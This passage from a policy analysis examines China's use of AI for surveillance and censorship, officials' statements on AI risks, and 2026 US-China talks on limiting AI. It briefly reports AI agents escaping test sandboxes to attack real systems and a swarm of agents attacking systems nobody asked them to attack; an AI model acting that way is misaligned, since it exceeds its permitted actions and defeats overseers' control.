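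The companies gained as well. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6%. Many were commercial products with no police use. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. They probably gained because police work let them train on huge collections of faces, and what they learned also improved their other products. The gains didn't come at the expense of companies without contracts. However, most of the new products were small improvements, and the researchers don't claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation or that AI is the main source of political stability.

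This contradicts the claim, part of the dictator's dilemma, that repression reduces growth. Spending on repression funded research in facial recognition. A government with that experience has less reason than others to see AI as a threat, and it has companies that would lobby against limits.

### AI in censorship and propaganda

Platforms also now use AI for much of their censorship. In the early years people read the posts, but they couldn't keep up with more than a billion users. According to Law, WeChat, Weibo and the video app Douyin now scan text, photographs and video automatically. The scanning includes private messages. In September 2025 a microphone at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user later described sending a colleague a joke about immortality. The message disappeared from the user's phone,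 and the colleague never received it.

AI makes the first pass at censorship, and people decide the doubtful cases. Law says it's unclear whether this has saved much money overall. Protesters can still use tactics the software isn't prepared for, as they did in November 2022 when they held up blank sheets of paper, with no words to detect.

Newer models would probably be better at separating criticism from mobilisation than the filters of 2013, which often misjudged posts about protests. The models that Liu and colleagues tested did this almost perfectly, but on tidy sentences written by researchers, which are much easier to classify than the slang and wordplay on Weibo. Rory Truex, a political scientist, quotes a related worry that autocrats could replace the people who now carry out their orders, and who sometimes refuse to be cruel, with software that has no such scruples.

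A chatbot can spread propaganda by presenting the official view as a plain answer to a question. The *People's Daily* has been assembling a "mainstream values corpus", a set of approved texts for training Chinese models, and in May 2024 the CAC revealed plans for a chatbot that follows Xi's political philosophy. Language models could also write the distracting comments that Roberts calls flooding. Government workers have written huge numbers of these by hand, so AI would save labour but might not change much of what people read.

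### The digital dictator's dilemma

Eddie Yang, who worked with Roberts on the encyclopedia study, argues that repression makes the censor's AI less accurate. He called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Platforms train censorship software on past posts to recognize dangerous speech, but people who fear punishment stop writing what they think or use coded language. The more the state punishes them, the fewer honest posts the software has to learn from.

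Suppose people would naturally use 100 phrases to call for a strike but are too afraid to post 90 of them online. The software learns only the other ten. On a quiet day it seems to work well, because those ten are all that anyone dares to write. Then a factory collapses, people are too angry to be careful, and most of what they write contains phrases missing from the software's training data. The problem would therefore be worst in a crisis, when a ruler most needs the censorship to work.

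Yang tested the idea on 10 million Weibo posts, according to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). To approximate Chinese censors' methods, Yang scored the posts with a political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. The software became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang's 2025 conference paper, adds that the loss of accuracy was greatest during political crises.

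More data of the same kind barely helped, because another million cautious posts contain the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, did help. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, a 2023 article by Yang and a co-author, describes this as one half of a two-way exchange: data from democracies improve the tools of repression, while censored text from autocracies affects AI in democracies. A censoring state is therefore better off if other countries have free speech, as long as it can collect what people say there.

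Foreign data are only a partial remedy. Farrell points out that Chinese speakers abroad discuss different things than people in China would if they were free to. Law, who is more pessimistic, says that the code words on Weibo often don't appear on foreign platforms, and that in academic simulations the added data didn't make up for the bias in the domestic data. Hiring foreigners to write examples wouldn't solve this either, because understanding the slang takes deep local knowledge.

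One reader who commented on Farrell's article doubted that any of this matters much to the Party, which has ruled since 1949 with the help of local officials and informants and without good data on public opinion. This is a fair objection to the idea that bad data could bring down the government, but a weaker one to Yang's narrower finding about accuracy. A better reason for doubt is that Yang's experiment concerned software that learns from labelled posts, whereas a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of uncensored text from around the world. It might recognise a call to strike that never appeared on Weibo. If so, a cap on capability would preserve a dilemma that more capable AI would ease.

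Yang's finding conflicts with *AI-tocracy* less than it first appears to, because fear distorts data about people's opinions much more than data about their faces. People can hide what they think from a platform more easily than they can hide their faces from a camera. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) draws a similar distinction, arguing that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect and bad at finding unknown opponents in a large population.

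Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can never remove the trade-off between flagging innocent people and missing real threats. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of them real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. The police can investigate them all and make enemies, or raise the threshold and miss some of the ten. Better AI can't remove this trade-off in principle, but it can make it much milder. At 99.99% accuracy, the same scan would flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for police to check by hand. That accuracy would be hard to reach when people keep changing their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials can abuse even an accurate system. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned some bank depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them from travelling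 to a protest.

### What this means for limits on capability

Since filtering takes little away from an AI system and AI strengthens control, a government that fears what chatbots might say has little reason to accept a limit on how capable they become. It can let its companies build the best models they can and add the restrictions afterwards. This can still work even though DeepSeek refused well under half of Pan and Xu's questions, because the earlier inequality depends on the share of political risk removed, not the share of questions refused. If the Party mainly fears organised crowds, refusing most requests to organise one in China removes much of the danger, even if the model sometimes answers a question about history.

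The gains from surveillance are a weaker argument against a cap than they seem. A limit on training larger models would leave existing cameras running, and the systems in *AI-tocracy* date from before ChatGPT. The government would lose whatever more capable models could add, such as reading coded speech or sorting false alarms from real ones, but nobody knows how much that is. Noam Yuchtman, one of the economists behind *AI-tocracy*, told Laursen, in *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, that it was an open question how far progress in facial recognition spreads to other kinds of AI.

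Two findings would reverse the conclusion. The first is a controlled test showing that political tuning harms programming or reasoning, and does more harm in stronger models. A censoring government would then fall further behind its rivals with each generation of models, and a limit that bound everyone would let it keep its censorship without losing power relative to them. The second is evidence that filters fail more often as models improve. Researchers could test for this by asking each new model from the same Chinese companies the 145 questions that Pan and Xu published for reuse. If newer models gave forbidden answers more often while the rules stayed as strict, the Party would have a reason to slow AI down that it doesn't appear to have now.

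## What do China's leaders say they fear from AI?

When Chinese officials warn about AI and control, they may mean that AI could spread speech the Party forbids or that people could lose control of AI itself. Filters can block much of the forbidden speech, but the risk of losing control is a reason to limit how powerful AI becomes. Official texts since 2023 express both fears. In September 2026 the minister of state security put political speech at the top of his list, while an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main censor, ranked loss of control above harmful content.

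### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the most detailed of these texts in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. He began with reasons to build AI. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, he wrote that AI "must be treated as a strategic industry", with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition and wanted a "systemic leap" in China's capabilities. He then turned to the dangers, which he treated as problems to manage while China develops AI.

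The table gives his six risks in order, from the Chinese text in JRJ (金融界, 2026), *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, a report on a financial news site.

| Risk | What Chen points to | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, automated accounts, mass-produced political rumours | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make it easier to find and exploit software flaws | American models, and the states and groups able to attack with such tools |
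| Espionage and leaks | Automated data collection, sensitive data typed into foreign AI products, flaws in open-source agents | Foreign spies and careless users in China |
| Monopoly | Trade blacklists, technology controls, closed-source systems | Countries that lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility, outdated laws | The spread of AI through society |
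| Warfare | Intelligence and targeting in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran | Armies that use AI well |

Chen begins his discussion of political security by noting that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and that daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. He writes that "hostile forces", the Party's old phrase for foreign enemies and the people it links to them, use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which he calls opinion warfare and cognitive warfare. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this "poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

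The Party uses "political security" to mean the safety of its own rule, so information can threaten it without being false. IANS's *Chinese govt fears open-source AI could undermine information control* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes the ministry's worry that hostile forces could use AI to spread information that contradicts the official account of protests, the crackdown on Muslim ethnic groups or Taiwan.

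Chen describes enemies who use AI to write enormous numbers of posts. This is closer to what censors have long fought on social media than to the worry behind the chatbot rules, which are meant to stop a Chinese chatbot from giving its user a forbidden answer. Neither filters on Chinese chatbots nor a cap on Chinese models would affect posts written with a foreign model.

Loss of human control is not one of the six. Chen comes closest under social governance, where he writes that opaque algorithms may amplify prejudice and that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible. These problems fall short of losing control, since a bank whose software refuses loans for no clear reason can still switch it off. Chen also describes cyberattacks as entering a fully automated stage of "AI against AI", but with states and organisations behind them.

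Five of the six dangers on Chen's list come largely from outside China. A capability limit on China alone would leave foreign spies and American hacking tools as they are, and would probably make the country more dependent and its army weaker. A limit that also bound the United States could reduce the dangers of cyberattack and AI warfare, so Chen's list is not an argument against every agreement.

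However, none of the remedies that China Daily attributes to Chen would cap AI's capabilities. They are closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring risks, faster legislation, and more research into computing chips and software, which would raise those capabilities. Chen also wants fair international rules and opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, notes that he did not mention the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. Beijing rejected those calls, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

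### Xi Jinping on human control

In May 2023 the National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, called for better security governance of network data and AI. That phrase could cover censorship, hacking or the loss of human control over AI. Xi has spoken more directly about loss of control, but only recently.

In April 2025 Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he called for self-reliance, practical applications and a nationwide effort to mobilise resources. He also told the session that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. Zhang Xin (张欣), in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary on the website of the state-run *Global Times*, listed those risks as biased algorithms, misuse of data, leaks of private information, deepfakes, job losses, ethical failures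 and, as the extreme case, "even" technology running out of control. Deepfakes were the only item close to forbidden speech.

Xi said much more about loss of control on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how people would live with machines once they began to think, and how to ensure safety once algorithms took part in decisions. The *People's Daily* later quoted both questions in *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (人民日报, 2026). One of the four points in his speech was about risk. On this point, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (新华社, 2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and should be humanity's "trusted tool". He wanted timely measures against loss of control, backed by technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The lines Xinhua quotes on this point also warn against misuse of AI, but they don't mention rumours, ideology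 or hostile forces.

Xi's question differs from the concerns on Chen's list. He asked in public how people will live with thinking machines, so he has at least heard the argument that worries Max Tegmark, the physicist who expects Beijing to stop short of AGI out of self-interest. But Xi drew a milder conclusion. He compared AI to a legendary fast horse that should run both quickly and steadily, and Xinhua's reporters added that the aim was not to shackle AI development. A government can carry out monitoring and emergency response while development continues.

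Xi also opposed stretching national security to cover AI and putting one country's security above another's. He was evidently objecting to American export controls, which Chen discusses under monopoly. This grievance could make China's leaders less willing to accept a capability limit if Washington proposed it, because a cap on training runs would look much like a better-justified chip ban.

Since the speech, officials have often used the phrase "safe and controllable". On 1 December, the *People's Daily* article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (人民日报, 2026) described safety and controllability as increasingly a precondition for high-quality AI development. "Controllable" could mean controlled by people rather than machines, by the Party rather than its critics, or by China rather than foreign suppliers. "Under human control" is more specific, but a powerful AI that obeyed the Party perfectly would also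 fit that description.

### Why the censors rank loss of control higher

Twelve days before Chen's essay, the CAC gave a list of its own. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, told reporters on 1 September that AI posed five main risks. CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026), in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, gives them in order:

1. Technical weaknesses that developers can't fully remove, such as opaque reasoning.
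2. Leaps in capability, which bring the danger of "extreme loss of control".
3. Agents with sweeping powers over a computer, which attackers can hijack.
4. Misuse, including illegal and harmful content, risky biological research and lost jobs.
5. Technological hegemony, including the use of foreign training text for "values infiltration".

Wang Lihong cited recent incidents at several technology giants as examples of loss of control. During safety tests, AI agents had escaped from sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, and attacked real systems outside. These incidents are loss of control in the strict sense, a risk that the body that runs Chinese internet censorship ranked two steps above harmful content.

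Wang Lihong also said that AI's dangers were shifting from "generating harmful content" to "taking actions autonomously". This supports the idea that worry about speech led officials to take up loss of control. China built a regulator, the CAC, to police what software shows people. When software began to act autonomously, the CAC already had the staff, filings and authority to look into it. Sheehan has also described the CAC widening its attention in this way.

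The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers a similar mixture of risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, reports that the 2024 version lists "cognitive" risks, meaning effects on what people think, alongside technical ones such as tampering and poor interpretability. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), a short unsigned article, reports that the 2024 version also raised concern about AI rivalling human control, and that the 2025 version included principles to stop AI from "breaking loose". A third version came out in September 2026.

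But speech has taken priority over loss of control in the binding tests, which matter most. The framework raised loss of control in 2024, yet the testing standard that took effect in November 2025 had no test for it. Part of the delay may be because developers worldwide are less sure how to test for loss of control than for a forbidden slogan.

Censorship may also have had little to do with putting loss of control on the agenda. Wang Lihong was reacting to incidents that would have alarmed a cybersecurity official in any country. Those incidents can't fully explain it, because the first framework came two years earlier, but researchers around the world were already discussing the danger by then. The CAC's history explains fairly well why this agency took up the subject, but it doesn't show that China would have ignored the subject without a censorship agency.

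Counting how often Chinese texts mention loss of control would also exaggerate the concern, because writers use the term loosely. Li (李, 2026), in *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦*, a commentary in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, applied "extreme loss of control" to agents that criminals hijack and use to break into other systems, even though the criminals control those agents. Wang Lihong had distinguished hijacked agents from escaping ones.

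The fear of AI acting on its own sometimes overlaps with the fear of its effect on public opinion. Beijing Review, a state magazine, reported the security ministry's warning about a "war of cognition" in which AI collects data, writes content and chooses its targets without human participation. The harm would be to public opinion, and the ministry's answer was to control the sources of data.

### Open-weight models and information control

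IANS reports that Party officials fear advanced AI could help people bypass censorship, and could also help hackers, terrorists and makers of biological weapons. A government that feared forbidden speech above all else would have a strong reason to restrict open-weight models, which people can run without a company filtering the answers. But IANS also reports that Beijing promotes cheap open-source AI to developing countries, much as it promoted its Belt and Road programme of infrastructure abroad.

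By the beginning of August 2026, this worry had led to meetings but no reported rule against publishing models. According to IANS, officials had met leading AI companies to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The proposal seems to fit a wish to keep valuable technology from rivals, or dangerous tools from foreign attackers, better than a fear of speech at home, because foreigners would be the ones to lose access. It might still help censors by accident. A company can't reliably keep a model's parameters from any one country once it posts them on a public website, so denying them to foreigners would probably mean not publishing them at all, even for people in China.

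Chen's essay doesn't settle the matter. When discussing espionage, he warns that flaws in open-source agents such as the popular "Lobster" tool could lead to remote hijacking and leaked data, not forbidden answers. When discussing monopoly, he attacks other countries for building closed systems. On the day his essay appeared, Xi offered the BRICS countries five proposals that included open-source AI, according to a headline in Caixin (财新, 2026), *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*. It would be awkward for Beijing to ban open-source AI domestically while Xi was promoting it to other countries.

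Open models can also serve information control, because the effects of their training remain when others use them. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* discusses how China exports information control through AI, and how Chinese models may give easy access to dangerous information. A foreign company that builds on a Chinese model may pass on its evasions about Taiwan without noticing. Open models therefore give China's censors some influence over many people elsewhere, even though the censors lose some control over the few people in China who run an altered model.

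Even a ban on publishing parameters would be a developer duty concerning release rather than a capability limit, because companies could still train stronger models and keep them private. Of the two fears, forbidden speech gives a government more reason to choose that kind of rule, because a model that nobody outside the company can reach can't expose the public to such speech but could still escape its developers' control.

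### How far the statements reveal belief

The security ministry has an interest in finding threats, because threats justify its budget and powers. Greitens (2025) finds that the ministry has become more prominent under Xi and apparently more influential politically. Lingua Sinica's *Turtles for the Traitors* describes a review of three years of the ministry's WeChat posts by China Digital Times, which tracks Chinese censorship. China Digital Times found that the ministry saw hostile foreign activity in the most routine parts of daily life, so it will also see such activity in AI.

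Chen's order of risks also looks less revealing beside his other writing. In April 2026 he published an essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* on the threats facing China in general. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) reports that this essay also lists six categories, with foreign-backed subversion first and the great-power technology contest last. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* covers an earlier article for the CAC's journal, in which Chen called internet rumours the most prevalent hazard online. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reports that his ministry warned in July 2025 that misused AI could become a "hidden weapon" for disinformation and ideological confrontation.

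Chen puts subversion or rumour near the top of his lists whatever the subject, so its place at the top of his AI list is weak evidence of what he fears from AI in particular. The repetition suggests that the ministry means what it writes, or at least that its position is stable, but it doesn't show that Xi shares the ranking.

The three statements would also be more convincing if they went against the interests of the speakers' own institutions. Xi was speaking to foreign guests at a conference where China wanted to look like a responsible leader on AI, and a promise to keep AI under human control sounds good and commits him to very little. Chen was writing in a magazine published by Chinese internet regulators, and he was asking for stronger reviews and a new monitoring platform. Wang Lihong's warning about escaping agents might expand the CAC's responsibilities. An official admission that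 a leading Chinese model had escaped its developers' control would be better evidence, because it would embarrass a national champion.

Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that the Party worries mainly that AI could weaken its political control. That is a fair reading of Chen's essay, but it fits Xi's July speech and the CAC's list less well. Senior officials may disagree, or each may be describing the part of the problem that their institution handles.

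China's leaders may also fear losing control of AI more than their public texts show. A minister who blames hostile forces for political rumours is describing an enemy the state knows how to fight, but one who wrote that nobody might be able to stop the next generation of AI would be admitting that the Party had approved, funded and promoted something it couldn't govern. Chinese editors have good reason to cut such a sentence. Information control therefore makes the leaders' real views harder to read, and the absence of loss of control from Chen's six risks could reflect either indifference or caution.

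## Has China accepted limits on building more powerful AI?

By early December 2026, China had not accepted any limit on how powerful AI may become. That year it agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, but it rejected an American executive's call to slow down. These decisions are better evidence of its willingness to accept limits than official essays about AI's dangers, because slowing down would have required China to give something up. They are still imperfect evidence, because no government publicly offered China a capability limit to accept or refuse.

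### The May summit

Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that keeping the American lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead.

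The following week, The Standard quoted Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, as saying the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

None of this required much of China. A protocol against criminals would make companies guard their models better, which is a developer duty, and both governments already want to keep hackers away from powerful models. The Carnegie Endowment noted that an earlier dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, had made no meaningful progress. But by May 2026 American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same, so each country had more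 to fear from the other's models.

Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical talks, not political ones, and would spend the next month deciding which ministries should send officials. Technical talks can produce shared definitions and tests, but the specialists who attend them can rarely commit a government to limits on building more powerful AI.

### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's replies

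On 12 September, the day before Chen Yixin's essay on AI's dangers appeared, the head of the American AI company Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI progress (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

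Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. Limiting the rate of progress is a capability limit, although he did not ask anyone to halt training.

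Amodei also asked the United States to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Under the plan as written, China would slow down while behind the United States and with fewer chips.

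Two Chinese ministries had responded by 14 September. The commerce ministry took it as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". As Stan observes, the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Guo, at the foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. In the remarks the press quoted, neither ministry discussed whether AI was advancing too fast to control.

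Chinese commentators gave fuller reasons. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who argued that companies call for a slowdown when their lead is shrinking and that none of them would really slow down. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, made the better objection that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants restrictions that would slow China down and widen the American lead. State media choose experts who agree with the ministries, so their agreement means little, but Xiang is right about the tension in Amodei's plan.

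### A dialogue and an incident channel

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Chinese and US officials had discussed AI the weekend before, in talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as part of wider consultations on trade. Bessent focused on setting up a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

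Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed at the summit to establish that channel, for communicating about AI incidents, and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

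Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the meeting left the two countries' technological rivalry unresolved.

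Nothing in the agreement restricts what a Chinese or American company may train. A dialogue isn't a constraint of any kind. The channel is closest to a developer duty, because it resembles the incident reporting that regulators ask of companies, except that governments would do the reporting. It falls short of verification because each government would choose what to tell the other, and the other might not believe it.

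A commentary from early October shows what some people on the Chinese side wanted next. It came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. It then suggests three of them:

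- What counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control?
- Which incidents must each side report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if it doesn't?
- How can China take a full part in discussions of AI, and how can more countries be heard?

The proposal on incidents goes well beyond the summit text. A channel with deadlines and penalties would bind the Chinese state itself, something none of China's domestic AI rules clearly does. But the account isn't the foreign ministry's, and Beijing could easily disown the idea.

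It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Beijing Daily. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, Bessent says that the United States has established the dialogue and that the two countries are still setting up the incident channel. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month, in its introduction to an article by Gilad Abiri. Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be another duty on developers, the kind of constraint China already imposes at home.

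### The Hong Kong forum

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the part of the plan that had angered Beijing in September.

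Two days later, prominent Chinese AI experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should determine the speed of development. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where companies must meet strict safety requirements but are free to innovate.

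Gao and Gong spoke as experts, at a forum that made no rules. Their remarks are useful mainly because they gave different reasons from the ministries. The commerce ministry had complained of American hegemony, so China could still accept a fairer proposal without contradicting it. Gao objected to slowing AI development in general, whoever proposed it. If he represents official thinking, an American offer to lift the chip controls wouldn't be enough to win China's agreement. Xinhua's report on the forum didn't mention the argument over slowing down, so it doesn't show whether the leadership wanted his view publicised.

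Both American companies said they had slowed some of their work. According to Faisal, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and clean up its training data. That is some evidence against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down, although six weeks is a small part of the American lead.

### Four explanations for the refusal

China's refusal has at least four plausible explanations. Censorship may make limits unnecessary because filters already deal with the political danger. China may not want to freeze its position while it is behind. American export controls may make any proposal for limits look hostile. Or the government may want the growth and military power that AI brings. All four explanations fit what happened in 2026, but what would change China's mind depends on which apply.

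| Explanation | If Washington lifted its chip controls | If China caught up | If chatbot filters began to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship makes limits unnecessary | Little change | Little change | More willing |
| China is behind | Little change until it caught up | More willing | Little change |
| Export controls look hostile | More willing | Little change while controls remained | Little change |
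| Growth and military needs dominate | Little change | Little change | Little change |

**Export controls.** The September replies support this explanation best, because the commerce ministry and Xiang objected to the part of the plan that would have kept China behind. Anthropic uses similar language in a paper on competition with China, urging democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". A government that reads this has good reason to doubt that Anthropic's safety proposal is only about safety.

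Washington had loosened some export controls by May. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* mentions Nvidia's H200 chip among the products Washington had made easier to export, while the best chips and chipmaking machines remained tightly restricted. China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. The loosening was too limited to test the explanation properly, but it suggests that both governments are willing to bargain over chip controls.

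**China's position in the race.** Whether a country that is behind should refuse a limit depends on how the limit works. Suppose, for illustration, that American models score 100 on some measure of capability and Chinese models score 90, and that both gain 20 points a year, so China trails by six months. A freeze would keep China 10 points behind for as long as it lasted. If both countries halved their speed, China would still be 10 points behind, but it would need a year instead of six months to reach today's American level. A shared ceiling of 120 would let China catch up, because American models would reach it in a year and Chinese models in eighteen months.

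A country in second place should therefore dislike a freeze or an equal slowdown much more than a ceiling set somewhat above the best existing models. Amodei proposed slowing the rate of progress, which would suit China less than a ceiling. But chip controls would make even a ceiling less attractive to China. If they cut China's progress to 5 points a year, Chinese models would need six years to reach a ceiling of 120.

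China also appears to be closing the gap with the United States. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and a JPMorgan analysis that says openly published Chinese models came close to the American frontier over the summer. A country that expects to catch up soon has more to lose from a freeze than one that is falling further behind. Bessent's remark in May implies instead that Beijing wants guardrails because the United States is ahead. Both could be true, since a country can want rules for its rival's most dangerous systems while refusing to slow its own development.

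**Growth and military power.** Gao's remarks fit this explanation, as does Chen's description of AI as a strategic industry. But it is hard to test, because a government that wants growth and weapons would refuse almost any cap in almost any circumstances. There is also very little direct evidence from 2026 for the military half. The ministries did not mention the armed forces in the remarks the press quoted, though they probably would not have even if military needs had decided the matter.

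None of the Chinese officials or experts quoted in these exchanges said that censorship had made limits on AI unnecessary, though they would have been unlikely to say so in public. The argument that it did rests on the earlier evidence that filters cost little, weaken a model only slightly and deal with much of the political danger.

Rao reported that, over the weekend of 12 September, Beijing warned that AI threatened political stability while dismissing calls to slow down. If fear of forbidden speech made a government more willing to accept a capability limit, we would expect the ministries to have shown some interest then, but they showed none. The proposal was hostile to China, so they might have rejected it however much they feared chatbots. Their response is still evidence against the idea that fear of forbidden speech naturally leads a government to accept caps on capability.

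Export controls and China's position in the AI race are enough to explain what the ministries said in September, and the desire for growth explains what Gao said in December. Information control probably played a smaller part, by leaving officials who had filters with little reason to accept a limit they disliked for other reasons.

### The United States refused too

The American government also declined to limit AI capabilities in 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump vowed the same day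 not to "stifle" AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, cited in the same report, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, so the government was refusing a slowdown that a small majority of the public favoured.

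Other American leaders cited competition, a reason that would be familiar to Chinese leaders. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead. A week after the summit with Xi, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation.

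The United States also refused to limit AI capabilities, although it has no national firewall and its regulators don't give chatbot companies a list of forbidden political subjects. A government can therefore reject a capability limit without censoring, though censorship may still make a difference in China. Each government also cited the other to justify its refusal, so the two decisions weren't fully independent. If either country had agreed to slow down, the other's main argument would have been weaker.

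The two governments differed more over other kinds of constraint. By the end of 2026, China had placed stricter duties on developers, since the law requires its companies to test and register chatbots, while the American accord is voluntary. The United States had gone slightly further towards verification, because the accord gives a role to outside evaluators, whereas Chinese companies answer mainly to their own government.

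### Could China still accept a limit?

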